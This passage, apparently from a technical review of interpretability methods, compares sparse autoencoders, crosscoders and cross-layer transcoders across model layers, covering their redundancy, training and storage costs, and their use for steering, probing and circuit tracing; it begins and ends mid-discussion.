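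Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as lasting. Laptev and colleagues require only that the matched latent is active, whereas a high correlation or an accurate linear prediction also requires its activation strength to agree. If late layers mostly adjust the strength of existing features, both results could be right.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove the repetition between layers. They predicted each chosen layer's stream from the previous chosen layer with a linear map plus a constant, and trained the SAE only on the prediction error. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing several layers in turn with these SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest L0 values, and were usually better at removing a spurious association from a classifier.

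The linear map explained a large share of the variance, but the dictionaries became only modestly less redundant. With 80 active latents in Pythia-1.4B, the average similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.222 to 0.189. The share of variance that a linear map predicts is therefore a poor estimate of how many latents a suite duplicates. A few directions can carry most of the variance, as happens with massive activations.

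A residual-stream dictionary every few layers may be enough to identify which features are present in the second half of a model like Gemma 2 2B, where matches last for about five layers. The early layers are harder to skip because so few of their latents have convincing matches. MLP and attention dictionaries are worth adding to find out which sublayer wrote a feature. Even with all three, many latents will have no clear source, and tracing those requires interventions or a model of the sublayer's computation, such as a transcoder.

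## Can one dictionary cover several layers?

When one dictionary is trained on several layers, the same latent can describe a feature at every one of them, so there is no need to match latents between separate dictionaries. Designs differ in which layers a latent reads from and which it helps to reconstruct.

The table compares the designs for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, with a residual stream 2,304 wide), assuming one million latents in total for each design. Training compute is per token, relative to separate SAEs.

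| Design | A latent reads | A latent writes to | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Its own layer | Its own layer | 4.6 billion | 1 |
| Layer-group SAEs | One layer of its group at a time | The same layer | 4.6 billion | 1 |
| Multi-layer SAE | One layer at a time | The same layer | 4.6 billion | 26 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One fixed layer | That layer and all later ones | 33 billion | 7 |
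| Cross-layer transcoder | One MLP's input | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones | 33 billion | 7 |
| Acausal crosscoder | All layers at once | All layers | 120 billion | 26 |

These figures follow from the designs, since a latent needs 2,304 weights for each layer it reads and another 2,304 for each layer it writes to. In the two causal designs, latents spread evenly over the layers write to 13.5 layers on average. The compute column excludes running the language model and assumes that training doesn't exploit sparsity. Equal totals also put the shared designs at a disadvantage, because one shared latent may replace several near-copies.

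### One SAE for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained the simplest of these designs, the multi-layer SAE. It is an ordinary TopK SAE trained on residual stream vectors from every layer, with each vector as a separate example. In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, a text of 1,000 tokens gives 6,000 examples. The SAE gets no information about which layer a vector came from, and each latent has the same direction at every layer.

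The researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they looked at how a latent's activation is distributed over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share of its activation at that layer is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of the layer number under this distribution is 0 if the latent is active at only one layer. If a latent is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 4 on another, the variance is 0 for each token but 1 when the two are pooled.

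Real latents behaved much like this. A latent's variance on a single token was roughly 1% to 10% of its variance pooled over many tokens. The paper's abstract gives the pooled variance as about two orders of magnitude greater, which matches the 1% end of that range. A latent is therefore usually active at one layer for a given token, but that layer varies from token to token.

When activations were pooled over tokens, the average latent's variance in depth was 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents together. This share would be 0% if each latent were active at only one layer and 100% if latents had no preferred depth. It generally increased with model size, which is consistent with neighbouring layers being more similar in larger models.

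A latent can have a low variance and still be active at several layers. In a 24-layer model, activation spread evenly over all layers has a variance of about 48, while activation spread evenly over five neighbouring layers has a variance of 2, or 4% as much. The ratio alone therefore can't rule out features that last for several layers, as matched latents did in Gemma 2 2B. Plots for a single prompt are better evidence, and they show many latents active at only one layer. TopK may exaggerate this, because it sets a latent to zero when it slips from 32nd to 33rd strongest, even if its feature is still in the stream.

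The table shows how well some of the multi-layer SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, averaged over layers. Each SAE has 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and 32 of them are active for each vector.

| Model | FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

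The Gemma result is poor, even though the researchers trained that SAE on 2.5 billion tokens instead of 1 billion. Delisle and Tan's SAE for the middle layer of the same model raised the loss by only 0.089, though it used twice as many active latents.

Lawson and colleagues also trained single-layer SAEs with the same settings on the three smallest Pythia models. Excluding the last layer, the multi-layer SAE performed about as well at each layer as the SAE trained only on that layer. For Pythia-70M, one dictionary of 32,768 latents (about 34 million parameters) therefore performed about as well as several dictionaries of the same size. It didn't seem to store a copy of each latent for every layer, since few pairs of latents had very similar directions. This check would miss copies whose directions had rotated a long way.

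Sharing one dictionary across layers reduces the number of latents to store and interpret, but it doesn't save compute. Training one multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate single-layer SAE of the same size for every layer on the same tokens.

A feature whose direction changes with depth would need several latents in this design. The researchers tested whether this explained the short-lived latents by using the tuned lens, a set of pre-trained linear maps (each with an added constant) that translate every layer's vectors into the last layer's coordinates. Single-token variance rose relative to the pooled variance, but the pooled share fell to between 37% and 41%. The overall results changed little, so coordinate differences that the tuned lens can correct don't seem to be the main reason the latents are short-lived.

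### Sharing a dictionary between similar layers

*Group-SAE* trains one SAE for each group of similar layers. The method measures the average angle between the residual stream vectors of every pair of layers, then repeatedly merges the closest groups. It uses the smallest number of groups for which the largest angular distance within each group, averaged over the groups, stays below 0.2. The last layer always has its own SAE because its activations are so different from those of the other layers.

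For each training token, a group's SAE receives the vector from one randomly chosen layer. Every SAE therefore trains on one billion vectors, however many layers it covers. If running the language model costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, replacing $L$ single-layer SAEs with $G$ group SAEs saves

$$1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

For example, if $A = T$, going from 11 SAEs to 5 saves 1 − 6/12, or 50%. That is also the largest saving the researchers report. But each layer contributes fewer examples, about 250 million in a group of four.

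Making every layer's SAE smaller would save just as much. The table compares the options at equal training compute. Each cell gives FVU, followed by the percentage rise in the model's loss.

| Model | Groups chosen by angle | Evenly spaced groups | Smaller SAE for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.108, 6.01% | 0.114, 5.40% | 0.115, 7.37% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.138, 5.94% | 0.145, 6.01% | 0.146, 7.10% |
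| Pythia-1B | 0.182, 6.43% | 0.189, 6.63% | 0.188, 8.10% |

In all three models, sharing an SAE across layers harmed the model's predictions less than shrinking the SAEs did. Choosing the groups by angle gave a lower FVU than spacing them evenly, but it had little effect on the loss, which was worse in Pythia-160M. The group SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than full-size SAEs for every layer, but had similar effects on predictions and similar or slightly better interpretability scores.

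*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes RouteSAE, which combines one shared TopK SAE with a router that picks a layer for each input. The paper reports that routing makes the features more interpretable. Because RouteSAE encodes only the chosen layer, it seems better suited to finding features than to following them through the model.

### Crosscoders

A latent in a multi-layer SAE has one direction but a separate activation at each layer. In a crosscoder, a latent instead has one activation per token and a separate direction at each layer. Two layers then share a feature if it is active on the same text in both, even if its direction has rotated.

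Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute the latent activations by adding up contributions from all layers, then reconstruct each layer separately:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

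$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^{\,l} \rVert_2$$

Here $d_i^{\,l}$ is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $l$. If a latent has a direction of length 1 at each of four layers, the penalty is $4\lambda f_i$, the same as for four separate SAE latents. The researchers chose this form partly so that they could compare the loss directly with that of separate SAEs. If they had instead joined the four directions into one long vector, its length would be only 2, which would halve the penalty.

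The version above is acausal, because activations at late layers can affect its reconstruction of early layers. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. This design is better suited to tracing how one feature leads to another.

Crosscoders might remove duplicate latents. Suppose two features persist through five layers and a third, built from them, is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

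Lindsey and colleagues tested the acausal version on the residual stream of an 18-layer model, against 18 separate SAEs. The result depends on what they held equal:

- **Same total number of latents.** The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which suggests that separate SAEs spend many latents on the same features.
- **Same training compute.** Separate SAEs were about twice as efficient at large budgets. A crosscoder with a given number of latents costs as much to train as 18 SAEs with that many latents each.
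- **Same number of active latents over the whole model.** The crosscoder had a much lower reconstruction error, because one active latent can describe a feature at every layer.

This is good evidence of duplication, though the researchers present it as preliminary and it covers only one model. They inspected the latents only informally and judged them about as interpretable as SAE latents.

Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable between layers than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even where the latent remained strong. The amount of drift varied a lot between latents, which may be one reason applying a single map to each layer, as in the tuned-lens test, had so little effect.

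The weakly causal crosscoder was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one, but needed three to four times as many latents to reach the same loss. The researchers also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. Performance changed steadily with window size, and no size offered a clearly better trade-off between compute and performance.

McDougall and colleagues released weakly causal crosscoders for all five Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. Each covers four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth (layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model). They have between about 64,000 and one million latents, with target L0 values of 50 and 150. Covering few layers keeps the parameter count down, since it grows with the square of the number of layers. Computation grows only roughly in proportion to the number of layers, because specialised code skips inactive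 latents.

To save training time, the team started the crosscoders from latents of existing single-layer SAEs. Combining latents from different layers produced many that represented nearly the same concept, which is further evidence of duplication between layers. The team therefore went through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards and, for each latent they kept, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. As a result, some of the consolidation in these crosscoders comes from their starting point and not from training.

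### How many layers does a crosscoder latent depend on?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span layers. They trained acausal crosscoders on eight residual stream sites in the middle of four models. For each latent, they set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured $S^\ell$, the average relative change in the latent's activation. Their measure of functional coherence is

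$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

Coherence ranges from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all layers matter equally. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40%, and removing any of the rest has no effect, the coherence is 1.6/0.8, or 2.

In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same calculation with the lengths of the decoder directions gave more than 7, so the latents write to nearly all eight layers, but their activation depends mainly on about two.

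This doesn't necessarily mean that the features are confined to two layers. Functional coherence measures how widely a latent reads across layers, and its feature may be present in more layers than that. If a feature is present at all eight, the encoder can detect it at the layer where it is clearest and ignore the others. A weakly causal crosscoder would do this by design, reading from one layer and writing to several.

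The comparison with separate SAEs is more worrying for crosscoders. Demou and colleagues tested both on six text classification tasks, scored by F1. They also tested their own version of the crosscoder, which adds factorisation and masking. Factorisation builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, and masking hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training.

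| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder was much worse at classification than separate SAEs in three of the four models. With factorisation, it did better than the separate SAEs, but factorisation alone didn't raise functional coherence. Coherence roughly doubled only when the researchers added masking, which lowered F1 in every model. Reading from more layers therefore can't explain why the factorised crosscoder was better at classification.

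Standard crosscoders also had the highest reconstruction error in all four models. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error was 1.58 for SAEs, 3.29 for the standard crosscoder and 2.03 for the factorised one. However, the crosscoders had only 64 active latents for all eight layers. If each SAE had 64 for its own layer, as the matched settings suggest, the eight SAEs would use 512 in total. Lindsey and colleagues' whole-model comparison counts the total across SAEs, which may explain why crosscoders looked so much better there.

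Masking and factorisation together seemed to produce more latents for concepts. A language model judged 3,319 of the 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B to have a shared meaning, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues warn that their judge isn't always reliable at this, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders on the residual stream describe which features are present, but not how the MLPs compute them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the stream at one layer and writes to that layer's MLP output and all later ones:

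$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. If several MLPs strengthen the same feature, one latent can account for all their contributions.

The researchers trained versions with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model replaced all of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

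They also built attribution graphs, which show how active latents influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The table compares graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million latents in total.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

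The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens along paths that contain no reconstruction errors. The completeness score gives partial credit to paths that do contain them. The two kinds of transcoder differ much more on the replacement score, probably because shorter paths are less likely to include an error.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a chain of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph reduces this chain to latents at layer 1, so the graph is much easier to read.

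### What do cross-layer transcoders cost?

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary of 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The dictionary would have about 67 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the language model. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents would have about 9 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours.

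Cross-layer transcoders need fewer latents than per-layer transcoders for the same performance, which offsets some of this. With equal training compute, the researchers found them better on some measures and about as good on others. Code that skips inactive latents would help the cross-layer version more, because most of its parameters are in the decoder.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used an open-source implementation to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The transcoder has 65,536 latents for each of 16 layers and was trained on 300 million tokens. Rounding the activation values reduced the storage they needed from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

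McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Per-layer transcoders remain a practical alternative for larger models. According to Neuronpedia, they were used in the first release of Circuit Tracer, an open-source library for building attribution graphs.

### Do they skip steps in the computation?

A latent that can write to every later layer may produce in one step a result that the model reaches in several. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In the Copenhagen example, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the per-layer graph, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the same interaction happens in the model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

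A LessWrong post goes further and argues that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits. Its main evidence is a hand-built network that takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP compares each pair, and the second combines the two results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both MLPs perfectly without using any latents at the second layer. Eight latents at the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder can't do this, and it recovered both steps.

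The post traces the problem to the sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \lVert d_i^{\,\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the vector formed by concatenating all the directions that the latent writes. If the latent writes vectors of equal length to nine layers, this vector is only three times as long as if it wrote to one, whereas nine separate latents would each incur their own penalty. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder penalty adds up the lengths instead, so writing to nine layers is penalized nine times as much as writing to one.

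A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, so the toy result shows that the shortcut is possible, not that it is common. The evidence from real language models is less direct:

- **GPT-2 Small.** Layer 0 of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data, the number was similar throughout.
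- **Gemma 2 2B.** Dearstyne and Maher found that latents in layers 0 and 1 made nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs. In per-layer graphs, the contributions were spread over the whole model.
- **A memorised software licence.** In Gemma 2 2B, per-layer latents for lists of present-tense verbs helped predict "sell" in the MIT licence. They also responded to 11 of 20 unrelated prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

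The licence example is the strongest of these, because the intervention shows that the verb latents affect the prediction. But the Gemma comparisons used dictionaries from different teams, so some of the differences could come from training. The researchers also concede that they can't rule out the cross-layer account without knowing the model's true computation.

Ameisen and colleagues' tests don't clearly favour per-layer transcoders either. When they perturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, and their errors built up slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

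The most obvious remedy is to penalise each layer's direction separately. The post's researchers hadn't tried this, but a commenter who had tried it on Qwen3 found that the number of active latents still varied between layers in much the same way. Another is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would also take less compute, but it would still allow shortcuts within that range.

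Draye and colleagues' 2026 results don't settle the dispute. Their transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variance and have replacement scores of about 0.8, but the lookup table in the toy network also reconstructed its targets perfectly. A better test is to block what one MLP passes to the next in the language model itself. If the two MLPs are only building up the same feature in parallel, the model's behaviour should persist. If it doesn't, the second MLP depends on an intermediate result, and a graph that omits that result is missing a step in the computation.

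## Which sites and layers suit which use, and at what cost?

Most steering work needs only one or two good dictionaries on the residual stream, while tracing a circuit takes dictionaries throughout the model. To detect a concept you can already describe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations usually works better than an SAE. Much current practice follows convention, because hardly anyone has tested the same use at different sites.

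### What do the released suites cost?

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. The main release has about 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if you count each sparsity level separately.

Training a single SAE takes comparatively little compute. Lieberum and colleagues could train one with 131,000 latents at 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, not counting the time to run Gemma itself.

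Each additional site or layer requires more storage. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. The team stored them because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as rerunning the model, and because many SAEs could then train on the same data.

Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released in December 2025, was larger still. They reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over 1 trillion parameters.

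The suites also cover different sites:

| Suite | Sites | Layers | Widest dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Attention, MLP and residual stream, plus transcoders for the 2B model | Every layer of two models, and three layers of the 27B model (residual stream only) | 1 million latents, on the residual stream at three layers of each smaller model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Attention, MLP and residual stream, plus transcoders | Every layer of five models | 1 million latents, on the residual stream at four layers of each model |
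| Qwen-Scope | Residual stream only | Every layer of seven models | 131,000 latents, at every layer of two models |

Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs at every layer with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents and target L0 values of 10 and 100. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with a wider range of widths and L0 values at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. They also released SAEs trained with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at these four layers. Studies that match latents between layers have lacked a same-site baseline, which these SAEs would provide.

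*Qwen-Scope* covers fewer sites but more models, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights on each token. At each of two sparsity levels, its SAEs for the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B still have about 54 billion parameters in total, twice as many as the model.

### One wide dictionary or many narrow ones?

An SAE with $M$ latents on activations of width $n$ has about $2nM$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Based on this formula, the table compares two parts of Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, the widest SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 and the narrowest full suite, which has 16,384 latents per dictionary and one sparsity level.

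| | One wide SAE | Narrow suite |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 1 | 78 (three sites in 26 layers) |
| Latents in total | 1.05 million | 1.28 million |
| Parameters | 4.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Training tokens | 16 billion | 4 billion |
| SAE training compute, relative | 1 | 0.29 |
| Activations to store, at 32 bits | 147 terabytes | 2,770 terabytes |

The two are about the same size. The suite takes less compute to train because Lieberum and colleagues gave each narrow SAE fewer tokens, but it needs about 19 times as much storage.

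The wide SAE has 64 times as many latents as the suite's dictionary at the same site, so it has much more room for rare features. With the suite, you can see where in the model a feature first appears and which sublayer wrote it, but many of the suite's latents repeat from layer to layer. If you need only one layer and know which one, the wide SAE is the better choice.

### Which latents can steer a model?

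Steering means changing a model's internal activations to push its output towards a concept. The simplest version adds a latent's decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The strength $\alpha$ matters a lot, since a small value does nothing and a large one produces gibberish.

A latent that activates on a concept won't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which reflect the tokens the model has read, from output features, which affect the tokens it produces. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, according to the model's final matrix. Each latent then gets two scores:

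- **The input score** is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list.
- **The output score** measures what happens when the researchers strongly amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $r$ is its rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability. The score is the increase in this quantity.

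If amplifying the latent raises the probability of one of the 20 tokens from almost zero to 0.6, making it the top-ranked token, the output score is about 0.6.

One latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

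Arad and colleagues scored 100 random residual-stream latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. This pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

This matches the change in token-aligned latents with depth, but the input score may not work for other models. The score compares the tokens that activate a latent with the tokens the latent promotes. This probably works in early layers only because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and predict output tokens. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, so an early latent for a word could get a low input score.

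The researchers then steered with each latent and counted how often tokens from its list appeared in the text. Passages averaged 0.5 to 0.6 such tokens for latents from all layers, about 0.8 for latents from later layers, and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with an output score of at least 0.9. So choosing a late layer helps, but choosing latents by output score helps more. The test is partly circular, though, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

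### Which layer is best for steering?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test, steering instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at each of four layers. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

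The table includes two supervised methods that learn a direction from labelled examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. ReFT-r1 is a trained method introduced by Wu and colleagues. The last two rows are from Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE test on the 9B model.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
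|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated | – | – | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Both supervised methods work better at the earlier layer, 38% of the way through the 2B model and 48% through the 9B model, than at the later one, about three-quarters of the way through each. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but the two lists for the 9B model seem about equally hard, since prompting scores almost the same on both.

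The SAE results are less clear, and too noisy to show which layer is better. The earlier layer of the 9B model did better in the original test, worse in the repeat and better again after filtering. Scores at the same layer differ by 0.10 to 0.25 between the original and the repeat, while the two layers differ by less than 0.10 within each test. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the gap between the tests.

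The filtered scores also make SAEs look more competitive than they are, because the SAE averages include only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better results by labelling latents differently. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scores about 0.6 on this benchmark. Prompting also scored higher with these labels, so the concepts may have been easier.

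They picked layer 32 because they expected steering to work well in the second half of the model. They picked layer 17 arbitrarily to test the method earlier in the model, and it worked there too, although they had tuned it only on layer 32. Leaving out the output score lowered performance only modestly, so good labels may partly substitute for it.

Where in the text the activations come from also matters. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from different source texts in three models in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. For each kind of source, they tried many layers and strengths and kept the best result. Directions built from the last token of a prompt asking for a behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for directions built from the average activation over a text that showed the behaviour. Steering seems to work best with activations from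 just before the model starts the behaviour.

These figures average several ways of building a direction, most of which don't use an SAE, but they suggest a reason the latents that activate most on examples of a concept can be poor choices for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour doesn't give the best results.

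All the SAE steering scores above are for the residual stream, so they don't show that it is the best site. Adding a vector to an MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the stream just after that MLP, as long as the model adds the output without rescaling it. The site does affect which directions the dictionary contains. An MLP dictionary could contain a useful direction that the stream dictionary lacks, but nobody seems to have compared the two for steering.

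A sensible way to choose a layer is to try difference in means at every layer, since it needs only a small set of labelled examples. You could then train or download one wide SAE at the layer where this method works best. This assumes that SAEs and supervised directions work best at similar depths, which is plausible but not well tested.

### Are SAEs useful for probing and monitoring?

A probe is a classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a text has some property. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on the same layers and concepts. The table gives the chance that a method scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

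| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

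SAE latents detect concepts poorly when researchers choose them by their automatic labels. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closes most of the gap with a linear probe trained on the same examples, but the probe is still slightly better at every layer. The ranking changed little when only about 1% of passages contained the concept, which is closer to the rate a monitor would face.

The layer hardly matters here, as most methods' scores differ by less than 0.03 between the two layers of a model. But this may be due more to the test than to the layers, because counting words does nearly as well as the best SAE latent. A language model wrote the passages and was told to include the concept, so the words often reveal it.

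The latents that detect a concept best are not the best for steering. Latents chosen for how well they detected a concept in labelled examples scored slightly worse at steering, on average, than latents chosen by their own text labels (0.157 against 0.165). This fits the difference between input and output features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs in harder conditions where they might help, such as scarce data, rare positives, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAEs at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but simple methods without SAEs worked about as well.

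There is less evidence on depth. In the studies described earlier, latents from the later layers of GPT-2 Small and the middle layers of Gemma 2 did best on classification. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a related measure of how well removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a spurious cue. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports these scores layer by layer for Gemma 2 2B. With ten latents removed, two early layers scored 0.239 and 0.243, so choosing between those two makes no practical difference.

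Compute matters more for a monitor than for a one-off experiment, because a monitor runs on every token. Wu and colleagues point out that you can compute a JumpReLU latent on its own, but you have to compute all the latents in a TopK dictionary to know whether one is among the largest and therefore active. In Qwen-Scope's TopK dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, computing them all takes about 268 million multiplications per token at one layer, or about 3% of what the model needs. Doing this at all 36 layers would take more multiplications than running the model.

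An SAE makes most sense for monitoring when you don't know in advance what to look for, because training a probe requires labelled examples of a known concept. Once the SAE has turned up a relevant latent, you can collect examples and train a probe.

### Why do circuits need dictionaries at many sites?

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They used these SAEs to study how the model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The teacher is" and "The teachers are".

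The method compares two prompts that differ in one word. Let $m$ be the model's log-probability for "are" minus that for "is". For each latent activation $a$, the researchers estimate how much $m$ would change if $a$ had its value from the other prompt:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}})$$

If $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation and the latent goes from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.5. A gradient gives this estimate for every latent at once. Because the estimate can be inaccurate in early layers, Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten points between the latent's two values. They kept the latents with large effects and estimated the links between them in the same way.

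They then checked how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ preserves when everything outside it takes its average value:

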